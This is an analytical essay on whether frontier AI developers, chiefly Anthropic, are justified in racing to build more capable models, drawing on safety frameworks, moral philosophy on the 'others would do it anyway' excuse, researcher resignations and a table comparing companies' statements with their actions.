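The best-documented case of copying is the safety framework, a company's published rules for testing its models for severe dangers and deciding which safeguards they need. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published its own later that year, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Google DeepMind had one too by the time sixteen companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Common Elements of Frontier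 AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. A later edition counted twelve frameworks. The practice has spread well beyond Silicon Valley, and the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes NAVER of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

Anthropic can't take all the credit, because METR came up with the concept and most of the companies published their frameworks only after governments brought them together in Seoul. But Anthropic did show that a company could publish such rules and keep competing. Without Anthropic, METR might have found another company to go first, though perhaps not as soon.

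Embedded evaluators are a clearer case, since Outlook India describes Altman's promise as directly mirroring Anthropic's. By November, however, Mowshowitz was complaining that neither company had given its evaluators the full access employees have, because letting outsiders near trade secrets is expensive and awkward.

Companies seem more willing to copy safety measures that cost little. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, said part of the strategy is for a frontier company to develop safety measures that cost so little that its competitors will adopt them. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a large financial stake in the company.) He compared this to campaigns for farm animals, which got many food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs. A handful of protesters could be enough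 to win a promise, because the change cost the companies little. He guessed that about half of the pledges, maybe more, had been kept.

A slowdown costs a company much more than switching to cage-free eggs, so rivals have a good reason not to copy it. The race to the top is probably a poor way to slow AI development, even if it works well for getting companies to test their models and publish risk reports. Amodei can believe in the race to the top and still ask for a law without contradicting himself.

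Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top as well, which draws its rivals into both races. He also thinks that Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate. If he is right, rivals that match its standards will still build something dangerous, and sooner. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind give him some support. They cover much the same dangers, such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but remain vague about what the company would do if it found one, so other companies may copy them without becoming much safer.

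### Does safety research need the most capable models?

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says research on frontier models is a major reason the company exists. It argues that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. It also argues that researchers need to see how a method's results change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic thought that only experiments on large models would produce convincing evidence of the danger.

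Suppose a safety method that works on one generation of models has a 75% chance of still working on the next. Its chance of lasting three more generations is only about 42%. People would need to retest it on each generation before relying on it, which requires access to the new model.

But the company running the tests doesn't have to be the first to train such a model. A developer that reaches the same level three months after its rival can run the same tests then. The delay is a drawback because, in the meantime, only the rival, which may be less careful, can look for the problem. Giving outside researchers early access to the rival's model would avoid much of this drawback.

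In September, Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into building AI well and what goes wrong when people don't. That is a good reason to have them but a much weaker reason to train better ones quickly, because if he is right, Anthropic's researchers could keep learning from current models for years. They would need more capable models mainly to find problems that today's models don't have, or to do the research for them. Karnofsky hopes AI will do the research, and thinks that even a few months with systems at roughly human level could provide millions of person-years of safety work. The same systems could also do millions of person-years of work on making AI more capable, so a lot depends on which work the company assigns them.

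Some critics doubt that a frontier company is a good place for this research. They argue that pressure from investors and a culture of building bigger models give the company strong incentives to conclude that the next model is safe. They also argue that a safety method that must be checked again on every generation is not good enough for systems far beyond human ability, because people might not be able to recover from the first failure. The second argument is a good reason to want better methods, but researchers might still need capable models to find them.

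In 2023, Anthropic admitted that its approach involved a difficult trade-off, because research motivated by safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It managed this partly by using the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research instead of releasing it. A company can therefore study a frontier model without selling it. But sales pay for the next model, and a developer that never sold anything would probably not stay near the frontier for long.

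### Do governments listen to a leading company?

A company at the frontier sees what the newest models can do months before anyone else, and Karnofsky wants it to use that position to inform the world. A good example is the report METR published in autumn 2026, which used Anthropic's private data to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November post on the blog Noahpinion, quotes METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The post also warns that outsiders have to take a lot on trust because much of the data is not public.

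Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that the AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, both published new forecasts after the report, and that Christiano called for a pause. Mowshowitz wondered why people had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying. Presumably they trusted METR more because it wasn't selling anything. So the company's data and openness to inspection may do more good than its own warnings, and it could provide both without being in first place.

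Governments have been harder to persuade. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's September essay, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. But Amodei points out that the voluntary accord the White House reached with AI companies later that month recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. So the administration accepted a fairly undemanding part of his plan and rejected the more demanding part. We don't know how much of this was due to Anthropic, because the attack on Hugging Face had given everyone a reason to want more oversight.

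Commercial success gets people to listen to a company, but also gives them a reason to doubt what it says. Karpf notes that while Amodei was asking for regulation, Anthropic was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. For instance, a rule that requires expensive safety tests could protect the companies that can already afford them.

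A safety researcher who joins a frontier company faces a smaller version of the same problem. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he and the company agreed that he could write freely about AI in general but would need its approval to write about his work there. He also expected informal pressure, and worried that his salary and shares might affect his judgement. He accepts that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who work on AI safety, which could make them think alike and make others reluctant to criticise the company. Governments might get better advice if they employed more of those people.

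### Should a careful developer arrive first?

Amodei says that if careful people refuse to build AI, either humanity loses its benefits or authoritarian powers build it instead. The fear of authoritarian states is the only reason for staying at the frontier that requires somebody to be ahead, and it fits awkwardly with his denial that the race to the top is a rush to be first.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough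 to make those other factors irrelevant.

The last question is the hardest for Amodei, since he warns in the same essay that people might lose control of AI. He could reply that a careful American developer is more likely to keep control than a careless one anywhere. But then his case would depend on Anthropic being careful rather than American, and staying ahead of OpenAI or xAI would matter just as much as staying ahead of foreign developers.

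The New Indian Express points out that Amodei wants the United States to slow down while widening its lead by restricting chips and preventing distillation. It applies the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. On its reading, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and having fewer chips does not make it more afraid. Yet Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

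Even if Amodei is right about China, that only means some American company should be ahead. That company doesn't have to be Anthropic unless the others are so careless that their lead would be nearly as bad as a Chinese one.

### Keeping up or pushing ahead?

The argument that "others would do it anyway" can support a developer keeping up, which means training models about as capable as the best that others already have. It fits poorly when a developer pushes ahead by training a model more capable than any that exists, because nobody else has built such a model yet. Someone else might build it three months later, but the first company will have made it arrive three months sooner and shown everybody that it is possible.

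The other reasons also give little support for pushing ahead. Researchers can study most problems on a model that matches the frontier, and a company in second place can still publish what it finds. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind. He thinks it works better for a leader, which "can pull others upward with more force", but he also sees a "real tension", because being ahead accelerates the field.

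One company's progress seems to have hastened another's release several times. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had told staff the previous autumn to launch a chatbot within weeks, after word spread inside the company that Anthropic was developing one. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its success alarmed Google, which announced its own chatbot, Bard, the following February. In December 2025, Altman reportedly declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later. We can't tell how much later these products would have appeared otherwise, but the executives were clearly reacting to their rivals.

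The first case is particularly awkward for Anthropic because it had kept Claude private and, if the report is right, a rumour was still enough to hurry OpenAI along. Keeping up also has a drawback, since a leader with a rival just behind it has less freedom to slow down than one without a close rival. In the forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter feared that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that presented themselves as safety-minded, were speeding each other up.

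In his interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky says he thinks Anthropic's presence speeds up the race only a little. He thinks too many people in AI don't want to slow down at all, because they don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He expects they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, and would hire more easily. Even if everyone who shares his worries left the industry, he thinks progress would slow only slightly. He would like it to slow, but thinks their departure would be bad overall.

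This was easier to believe in 2025. By September 2026, Alberto thought that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that other companies would struggle to catch up. If so, each is a large part of the other's reason to hurry, and neither can easily describe itself as just one of many competitors.

A company that only wanted to keep up would also have trouble knowing where the frontier was. Training takes months and rivals hide their best models, so the company would have to aim for the level it expects them to reach. If it guessed too high, it would pull ahead of them by accident. Evaluators embedded at each company could help if they could confirm how capable a rival's hidden models were without revealing how the rival had built them.

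### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

Several people believe Anthropic once promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. People began arguing about this in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the models set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks".

Anthropic's public documents express an intention not to speed up AI development, but contain no clear promise. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it had begun releasing Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Neither statement rules out releasing the most capable model.

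The other accounts are recollections. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The quoted wording is from *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about that model, which adds that this was never a hard public commitment. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled an October 2022 conversation with Amodei in which, as he understood it, Anthropic planned to train models at or beyond the frontier for research, but to release only second-best ones and wait for someone else to move first. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack but not at the very front.

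Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, remembers it differently. He said that when he was trying to understand the company's strategy before he joined, he never got the impression that it would avoid advancing the state of the art. The strategy seemed to him vaguer, more about thinking carefully about each release. Some people also denied that Claude 3 had broken any promise, because on most tests it was little better than GPT-4, which was already a year old.

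The recollections are too similar to dismiss, since Moskovitz and Gwern had no obvious reason to invent the same story. But Amodei may have described a plan that they heard as a promise, and no published record of the conversations shows which it was. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* makes the milder complaint that Anthropic at least let important supporters hold a belief it could easily have corrected, and this seems justified.

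Whatever Amodei said in 2022, he no longer wants to stay behind the frontier. The older plan was to nearly keep up with it, and the people who heard that plan evidently thought this would be enough for useful safety research.

### How much influence would be enough?

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that the risk of an AI catastrophe would be 20% without a certain careful developer. By taking part in the race, the developer makes everyone go faster, which raises the risk to 22%. Its influence must then remove more than 2 percentage points, or one-eleventh of the total risk, for the world to be safer with it than without it.

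A developer's influence on its rivals is also less certain than its effect on the speed of the race. If there is a 30% chance that rivals adopt practices that reduce risk by 5 points, and otherwise nothing changes, the expected reduction is only 1.5 points. The chance would have to be above 40% for the developer to do more good than harm.

Passing this test would show only that the developer's presence is better than its absence, not that it should lead. The next table, also invented, separates keeping up with the frontier from pushing it ahead.

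| | Risk added by speed | Risk removed by influence | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not taking part | 0 points | 0 points | 20.0% |
| Keeping up | 0.5 points | 1.8 points | 18.7% |
| Pushing ahead | 2.0 points | 2.5 points | 19.5% |

Here pushing ahead is better than not taking part, but keeping up is better still. Moving into first place adds 1.5 points of risk, while the extra influence removes only 0.7. The developer's influence as leader would have to remove more than 3.3 points for pushing ahead to be the best choice. In his footnote, Amodei says the race to the top "just doesn't work quite as powerfully" from behind. If the difference in influence is that small, even a small increase in speed could make leading a mistake.

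The answer also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that this might be easy, hard but achievable, or close to impossible. In the easy case, there is little risk to add or remove. Suppose that in the middle case the developer adds 2 points of risk by speeding up the race and removes 4 through its influence, while in the worst case it adds 4 and removes only 1. If the middle case has a 50% chance, taking part reduces the overall risk only if the worst case has less than a one in three chance.

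Anthropic would probably say that 1 point is too low for the worst case. It wrote that if safety turned out to be close to impossible, it would sound the alarm so that the world could stop dangerous AI. If a warning from a frontier company could bring about a global halt, it might be worth far more than all the copied safety practices. But the company would first have to recognise the worst case, and Anthropic wrote in the same document that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot.

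Nobody has measured these quantities. Carlsmith judges that Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, partly because he feels worse when he imagines the current AI industry without it, but he is less sure of this than he would like. He compares the first and last rows of the table and leaves out the middle one. Critics complain that Anthropic has never published an estimate of the risk it adds and the risk it removes. Any such estimate would be largely guesswork, but it would be more useful if it gave separate figures for staying level with OpenAI and for getting ahead of it.

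## Is it wrong to build something dangerous because others would build it anyway?

Suppose the good a developer does through its influence exactly cancels the harm it does by speeding up the race, so the world faces the same risk whether the developer builds or stops. This may be false of real companies, but it lets us consider the moral question by itself. Arms dealers also say that somebody else would make the sale if they didn't, and few people think this excuses them, though it is surprisingly hard to explain why it doesn't.

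### Glover's bandits

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He writes that most of us don't take it very seriously, but that it is very hard to dispute, especially for someone who thinks we should base moral decisions mainly or entirely on their consequences.

People often confuse the excuse that others would build it anyway with the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, the bandits feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit says he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Under Glover's Principle of Divisibility, a harm too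 small to notice counts as a fraction of a harm that people do notice, so each bandit has still taken the equivalent of one lunch.

The principle matters to people who work at large AI companies. If a company with 5,000 employees raised the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, that would mean 8 million deaths on average, or 1,600 per employee. An employee couldn't excuse herself by saying she was only one of thousands.

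But the principle doesn't help if somebody else would do the same thing anyway. Suppose another bandit is waiting outside the village to eat any bean that the first hundred leave behind. If one bandit goes home, the villagers still go without lunch. A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, can then object only by pointing to side effects. Glover mentions that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". A developer that refused to build might make it easier for the next one to refuse. If there are no such effects, the consequentialist has no objection.

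Course notes from Pomona College (2021) warn that if people accepted this result, they would excuse all sorts of terrible behaviour with bad arguments that their actions make no difference. A consequentialist might therefore prefer that few people knew about the idea. An AI company has a stronger incentive than most to believe such an argument, because it can earn billions of dollars by doing so.

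A different reply, found in earlier notes from Pomona College (2019), is that unfairness is bad even when it places no extra burden on anyone. This seems right about the bandits. In the developers' case, the unfairness would be that their shareholders and employees collect most of the profits while everyone on Earth shares the danger.

### What should George do?

The best-known example comes from *A critique of utilitarianism* (Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he has small children, and he can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on anyway, and that if George doesn't take the job, it will go to someone without scruples who will do the research with greater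 zeal.

A consequentialist would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. But George would do good partly by being less keen than the other candidate, which makes him a poor model for a frontier developer, since a developer has to do its research about as fast as its rivals to stay at the frontier. An employee who trains models can't deliberately work slowly for long either. Both would have to reduce the danger in some other way, such as through safety research.

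George would also be filling a job that already exists, whereas the founders of a new AI company create another laboratory. Even a consequentialist would hesitate if the older chemist had asked George to raise money and open a second weapons laboratory.

Williams thinks George would be right to refuse and that the consequentialist isn't asking the right questions. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) sets out his two objections. The first is to "negative responsibility", the doctrine that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. This doctrine makes George responsible for the other chemist's work. The second is that nobody can reason as a consequentialist and keep his integrity. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is, but the consequentialist expects him to drop it whenever somebody else's plans change the calculation.

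An AI researcher who believes that her company is being reckless can refuse to take part as a matter of integrity, without working out who would replace her. But integrity can also be a reason to stay, because if she cares most about making AI safe, she might betray that by leaving the only place where she can do the work. The argument from integrity is weaker for a company, which has no conscience of its own. Its founders do, though, and if they set it up to prevent a catastrophe, it would be giving up its purpose if it built the same thing as everybody else for the same reasons.

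Williams doesn't think integrity outweighs everything. In his other example, Jim arrives in a South American village where a captain is about to shoot twenty people but offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one. Williams supposes that utilitarians are right that Jim should accept, although he thinks the decision should be much harder than they make it. So saving enough lives can outweigh integrity, and people on both sides of the argument about AI think billions of lives are at stake.

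A rights theorist would say that the people George's weapons might kill have a right that he not help to kill them, and that the other chemist's willingness to help doesn't remove that right. A man who shoots somebody can't defend himself by saying that a second gunman was waiting round the corner. The laboratory's purpose would still matter to the rights theorist, since research on antidotes is very different from research on killing civilians.

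This gives a developer some defense, because it doesn't intend its models to kill anyone. Its employees are further removed from any harm, because each does only part of the work. So a rights theorist needs to explain both what we owe people we only put at risk and when an individual becomes responsible for what a group does.

### Complicity and replaceability

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what they intentionally take part in, whether or not they make a difference to the result. He discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which more than a thousand planes took part. The city would have burned much the same without any one of them, but each airman intended to do his part in the raid, and Kutz thinks this is enough to make him accountable for it.

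Employees of frontier developers are in a similar position if their work turns out to be wrong. They intend to help train a more capable model, and they know what it is for. Kutz's principle applies even to a safety researcher if her work helps prepare the model for release. She doesn't necessarily have to resign, because someone can have a good enough reason to take part in a harmful project and still owe something to the people it endangers, such as an honest warning.

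The principle fits the companies less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't intend to race together the way the airmen intended to bomb Dresden together. Each would be happy for the other to stop. The race is more like pollution, where many people cause a harm that none of them intends, and Kutz recognises that such cases are harder for his view. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) may help here. Two people who are not working together shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If that excused them, neither would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Five developers who each build because the others are building seem to be performing such a set of acts.

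William MacAskill, one of the founders of the effective altruism movement, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about careers. In "Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference" (2014), he argues that what matters is the difference between what happens if you take a job and what happens if your replacement takes it. He uses this to defend well-paid but morally controversial jobs for people who would give much of their pay to good causes. But three years later, he and Benjamin Todd advised readers of 80,000 Hours that it is nearly always a mistake to take a job that does serious direct harm, even if the overall benefits seem greater, partly because people who reason this way may easily have miscalculated.

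Someone who turns down a job is also rarely replaced completely. Suppose a company leaves a research job empty one time in four when its first choice declines. Declining then removes a quarter of the work on average, and more if the replacement is less good. If the replacement comes from a rival, the rival loses a researcher too. The excuse that others would do it anyway is therefore weaker for someone with unusual skills who helps train frontier models, and a company is harder to replace than any of its staff. The same reasoning supports a safety researcher's decision to stay if the company would otherwise hire somebody less worried or nobody at all.

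### Can a company put everyone at risk without asking?

The strongest moral objection to the developers is probably that they expose people to a risk of death without their consent. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said he thought there was a greater than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. The computer scientist Cal Newport found this statement more shocking than the resignation that had prompted it, and replied with a post titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

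Hubinger's estimate is not unusual. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

Almost everything we do puts somebody at some risk, so a rights theorist can't forbid every risk imposed without consent. That would rule out driving, since a driver might kill a pedestrian who never agreed to let her drive. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested in 2003 that we may expose people to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Pedestrians put up with drivers because they also benefit from roads, and because the law sets speed limits and makes drivers buy insurance.

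Frontier AI doesn't meet this standard very well. In Britain, a person's chance of dying on the roads over ten years is about one in 4,000, so Hubinger's figure is at least 400 times as high. His figure is for AI as a whole, but even a fifth of it would be at least 80 times the road risk. No insurer could compensate anybody for human extinction. AI may bring great benefits to the people it endangers, but they have had no say in whether those benefits are worth the danger.

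A developer can't answer this objection by pointing to a rival. Even if OpenAI would impose the same risk anyway, people still have a complaint against Anthropic for imposing it, and against OpenAI too.

Anthropic's defenders would reply that the risks are not the same, because a careful company makes everyone safer. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if a careful developer stays out and 15% if it takes part, even though its own models account for 6 of those 15 points. The developer exposes people to a new risk, but each person's overall chance of dying falls by 5 points. Nobody has to be sacrificed for anyone else, whereas one villager is when Jim accepts the captain's offer. If respecting people's rights meant leaving them in greater danger, it is hard to see how those rights would benefit them.

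I think most rights theorists would take this reply seriously, because we accept something similar in medicine. If an unconscious patient has a 20% chance of dying without an operation, a surgeon may perform one that lowers the chance to 15%, on the assumption that he would agree. But if the patient is awake, she has to ask him. The public can be asked too, and many people don't believe the developers' figures. The developers could also become very rich by building AI, and most patients wouldn't want their only estimate of the risk to come from a surgeon with that much to gain from operating.

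A company can't ask eight billion people for their consent, but it could ask governments to decide, and accept their decision. This consent would be imperfect, since the American government doesn't represent people in Kenya, but it would be much better than none.

The reply also depends completely on the company making people safer. We started by assuming that the risk is the same whether or not the developer builds. In that case, the surgeon doesn't help by operating, because another surgeon would do the operation if she didn't.

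### Is it "deontologically evil"?

A deontologist thinks that some acts are wrong even when they have better results than the alternatives. In the autumn argument about unilateral pauses, Scott Alexander listed the claim that racing to superintelligence is "deontologically evil" as one of the assumptions that could justify telling companies to stop unilaterally, and he rejected it. Mowshowitz is not a deontologist, but he thinks the description is about right. He allows that someone might want to build anyway, because cost-benefit analysis sometimes favors doing slightly evil things, but says that she shouldn't pretend the act isn't evil. He thinks anyone who helps build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason".

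According to Mowshowitz, Alexander compared working on frontier AI with using it, since customers also help to pay for the race. The comparison appalled Mowshowitz. He says one person's subscription has a tiny effect on the industry, while a developer's staff are actively making the dangerous thing. He sees the comparison as another version of "if I don't do the evil thing, someone else will", which he fully rejects. He is right that working on frontier AI and using it are very different in degree. But Alexander has a point if the claim is that we may never contribute at all, because a rule that strict has no obvious limit.

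People also disagree about whether such a rule should depend on what the builder believes. *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it should, because deontologists often care about a person's intentions. If that is right, it is worse to build AI if you think it may kill everyone than if you think the danger is imaginary. The argument has some merit, but it would be strange to blame a worried researcher at Anthropic more than a researcher elsewhere who has never bothered to look at the evidence, since we usually blame people for careless ignorance too.

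In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raises a different objection to Alexander's position. He says he learned from Alexander's own early essays to treat people in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same. He thinks Plan C, in which careful companies race ahead and then use their lead to make AI safe, fails this test because it encourages people to believe that they are the good guys and should therefore get there first. Their rivals can believe the same about themselves, as Catholics and Protestants both did in Europe's religious wars.

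Alexander replied that he wants everyone to pause or, failing that, the companies that take alignment seriously. He objects to telling the better side to surrender once bargaining has failed. He thinks both American parties lie constantly, but he supports the Democrats and wouldn't want their candidates to drop out halfway through a race. Likewise, he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or ask one country to give up all its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

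This answers Buterin better than it may seem to, because if everybody followed the rule "pause if the others will, and otherwise don't surrender to someone worse", everybody would pause. But the rule fails when people don't trust one another or when each is sure he is the careful one, and Buterin is right that most conflicts go this way.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) offers some comparisons of its own. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens raises a militia to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it manages to stop the cartels, should reward the militia or arrest it too. In another, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than those of the company already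 building one.

Pace's examples fit AI better in one way, because a careful developer's AI might kill everyone if that developer won, whereas a victory by Ukraine's army would not. Alexander's nuclear example comes closest, although keeping old weapons is less dangerous than racing to build an untested one. But Pace chooses cases in which a government can stop both sides, and plainly should. Alexander asks what the militia's members should do when nobody is going to stop the cartels, which is a hard question if the militia really would be less dangerous.

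### Coxon left and Hubinger stayed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. In a post on X that Fortune (2026) quoted, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. He said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press but express the same fear in private.

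He also said he was leaving the industry altogether. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake. He argued that researchers can see the danger but carry on because they think a competitor will go faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone, which is the objection about consent.

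Coxon gave up a lot of money to say this. He told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, or become his to keep. That doesn't show that he was right, but it makes it hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value.

Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was right about what people at Anthropic believe. He wrote that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and Fortune reports that he didn't think Anthropic was clearly on track to find one. He also said that current models pose relatively little risk, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. He worried that recursive self-improvement might come sooner than people expected.

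Coxon and Hubinger largely agree about the danger, and their different jobs partly explain why Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Coxon helped to make models more capable, so staying would have added directly to the danger. Hubinger works on making them safe, and if he left, Anthropic might replace him with someone less able or less worried. A consequentialist could consistently tell Coxon to go and Hubinger to stay.

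But Hubinger's reply makes it harder to defend Anthropic, where he works. He can't argue that Anthropic is justified in building superintelligence because it knows how to do so safely, since he says it doesn't. He has to argue that Anthropic is better than the alternatives, or that there is still time to find a plan. Joe Carlsmith is in a similar position. When he announced that he was joining Anthropic in 2025, he wrote that no private company should be able to impose this kind of risk on every living person. He agrees with Coxon's principle but thinks he can do more good inside one of the companies that break it.

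Coxon may have done more good by resigning than he could have in his job. Fortune reports that his post passed 100 million views within days. In May 2024, Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI drew 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", reached about a million. According to Fortune, the public mood had changed more than the argument had. That makes the effect of a resignation hard to predict, and an employee who resigns expecting a response like the one Coxon got will probably be disappointed.

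Amodei published his call for a slowdown four days after Coxon resigned. He didn't mention Coxon, but Infobae noted that he repeated Coxon's diagnosis point by point and disagreed only about whether to leave. Coxon told NBC that the problem was the institution rather than the people in it. If he is right, careful employees aren't enough to make a company safe, because it will keep responding to its rivals and investors.

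The forum discussion *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry* includes advice for people who agree with Coxon to call a researcher's work evil without calling the researcher evil. This leaves her free to change her mind gradually, while calling her evil would make it harder for her to leave and make her less likely to listen.

People who stay at an AI company can press it for the kind of limited pause that Irving (2026) defends in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, rather than accept a choice between building and quitting. But they can do this from the inside only while the company employs them. In October, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189* reported that OpenAI had fired three of its safety employees, which, whatever the reason, ended any good they could do from within the company.

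## Have the developers' actions matched their calls?

A developer waiting for an agreement still decides what to train, what to release and how much to let outsiders see. The table lists the main decisions since 2023 alongside what each company or its head had said.

| Developer | What it or its head had said | What it did | What this cost it | Who outside could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Musk signed the letter asking for a six-month pause (March 2023) | Musk founded xAI the same month and released its first model in November 2023 | Nothing | Anyone |
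| Anthropic | It would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models (September 2023) | Dropped the pledge (February 2026) | Some reputation | Anyone who compared the two policies |
| Anthropic | Mythos was too dangerous for the public (April 2026) | Held Mythos back (February to June 2026) | Sales and part of its lead | Anyone, in part, once Anthropic had announced the model |
| OpenAI | Pacing would be necessary at some point (July 2026) | Paused some training for two weeks (August 2026) | Two weeks of that training and a delay to its largest run | Nobody |
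| OpenAI | Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier (September 2026) | Paused more training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (late September 2026) | A major release planned for October | Anyone for the release, nobody for the training |
| Anthropic | Amodei called for slower improvement (12 September 2026) | Released Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) | Nothing | Anyone |
| Google | Hassabis supported Amodei's call (September 2026) | Released four Gemini 4 models (mid-October to 18 November 2026) | Nothing | Anyone |
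| Meta | Zuckerberg implied that the industry had no need to slow down (September 2026) | Delayed a Muse model | An earlier launch | Nobody |
| Anthropic | Outsiders should be able to inspect developers | Gave METR internal data (August to October 2026) | Staff time and a risk of bad publicity | METR, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| Anthropic | AI could be catastrophic for humanity (prospectus, October 2026) | Sold shares to the public (November 2026) | Nothing | Anyone |
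| Anthropic | Developers must slow down enough to be safe (November 2026) | Delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks | Up to six weeks on its next base model | Nobody |
| Anthropic | All frontier developers should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next | Adopted a 14-day wait | Very little | Nobody |
| Anthropic | It needed to get better at detecting misuse (November 2026) | Paused general release of new frontier models | Some sales | Anyone |

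Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the Future of Life Institute published the letter he signed. When he launched the company in July, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so he would build it. He did not break the letter's terms. The requested pause applied only to training models more powerful than GPT-4, and by xAI's own tests its first model, Grok-1, was weaker than that. But a halt at that level would have held OpenAI back while leaving xAI free to catch up.

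### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to keep them safe, a pause that could have been expensive. It removed that promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against.

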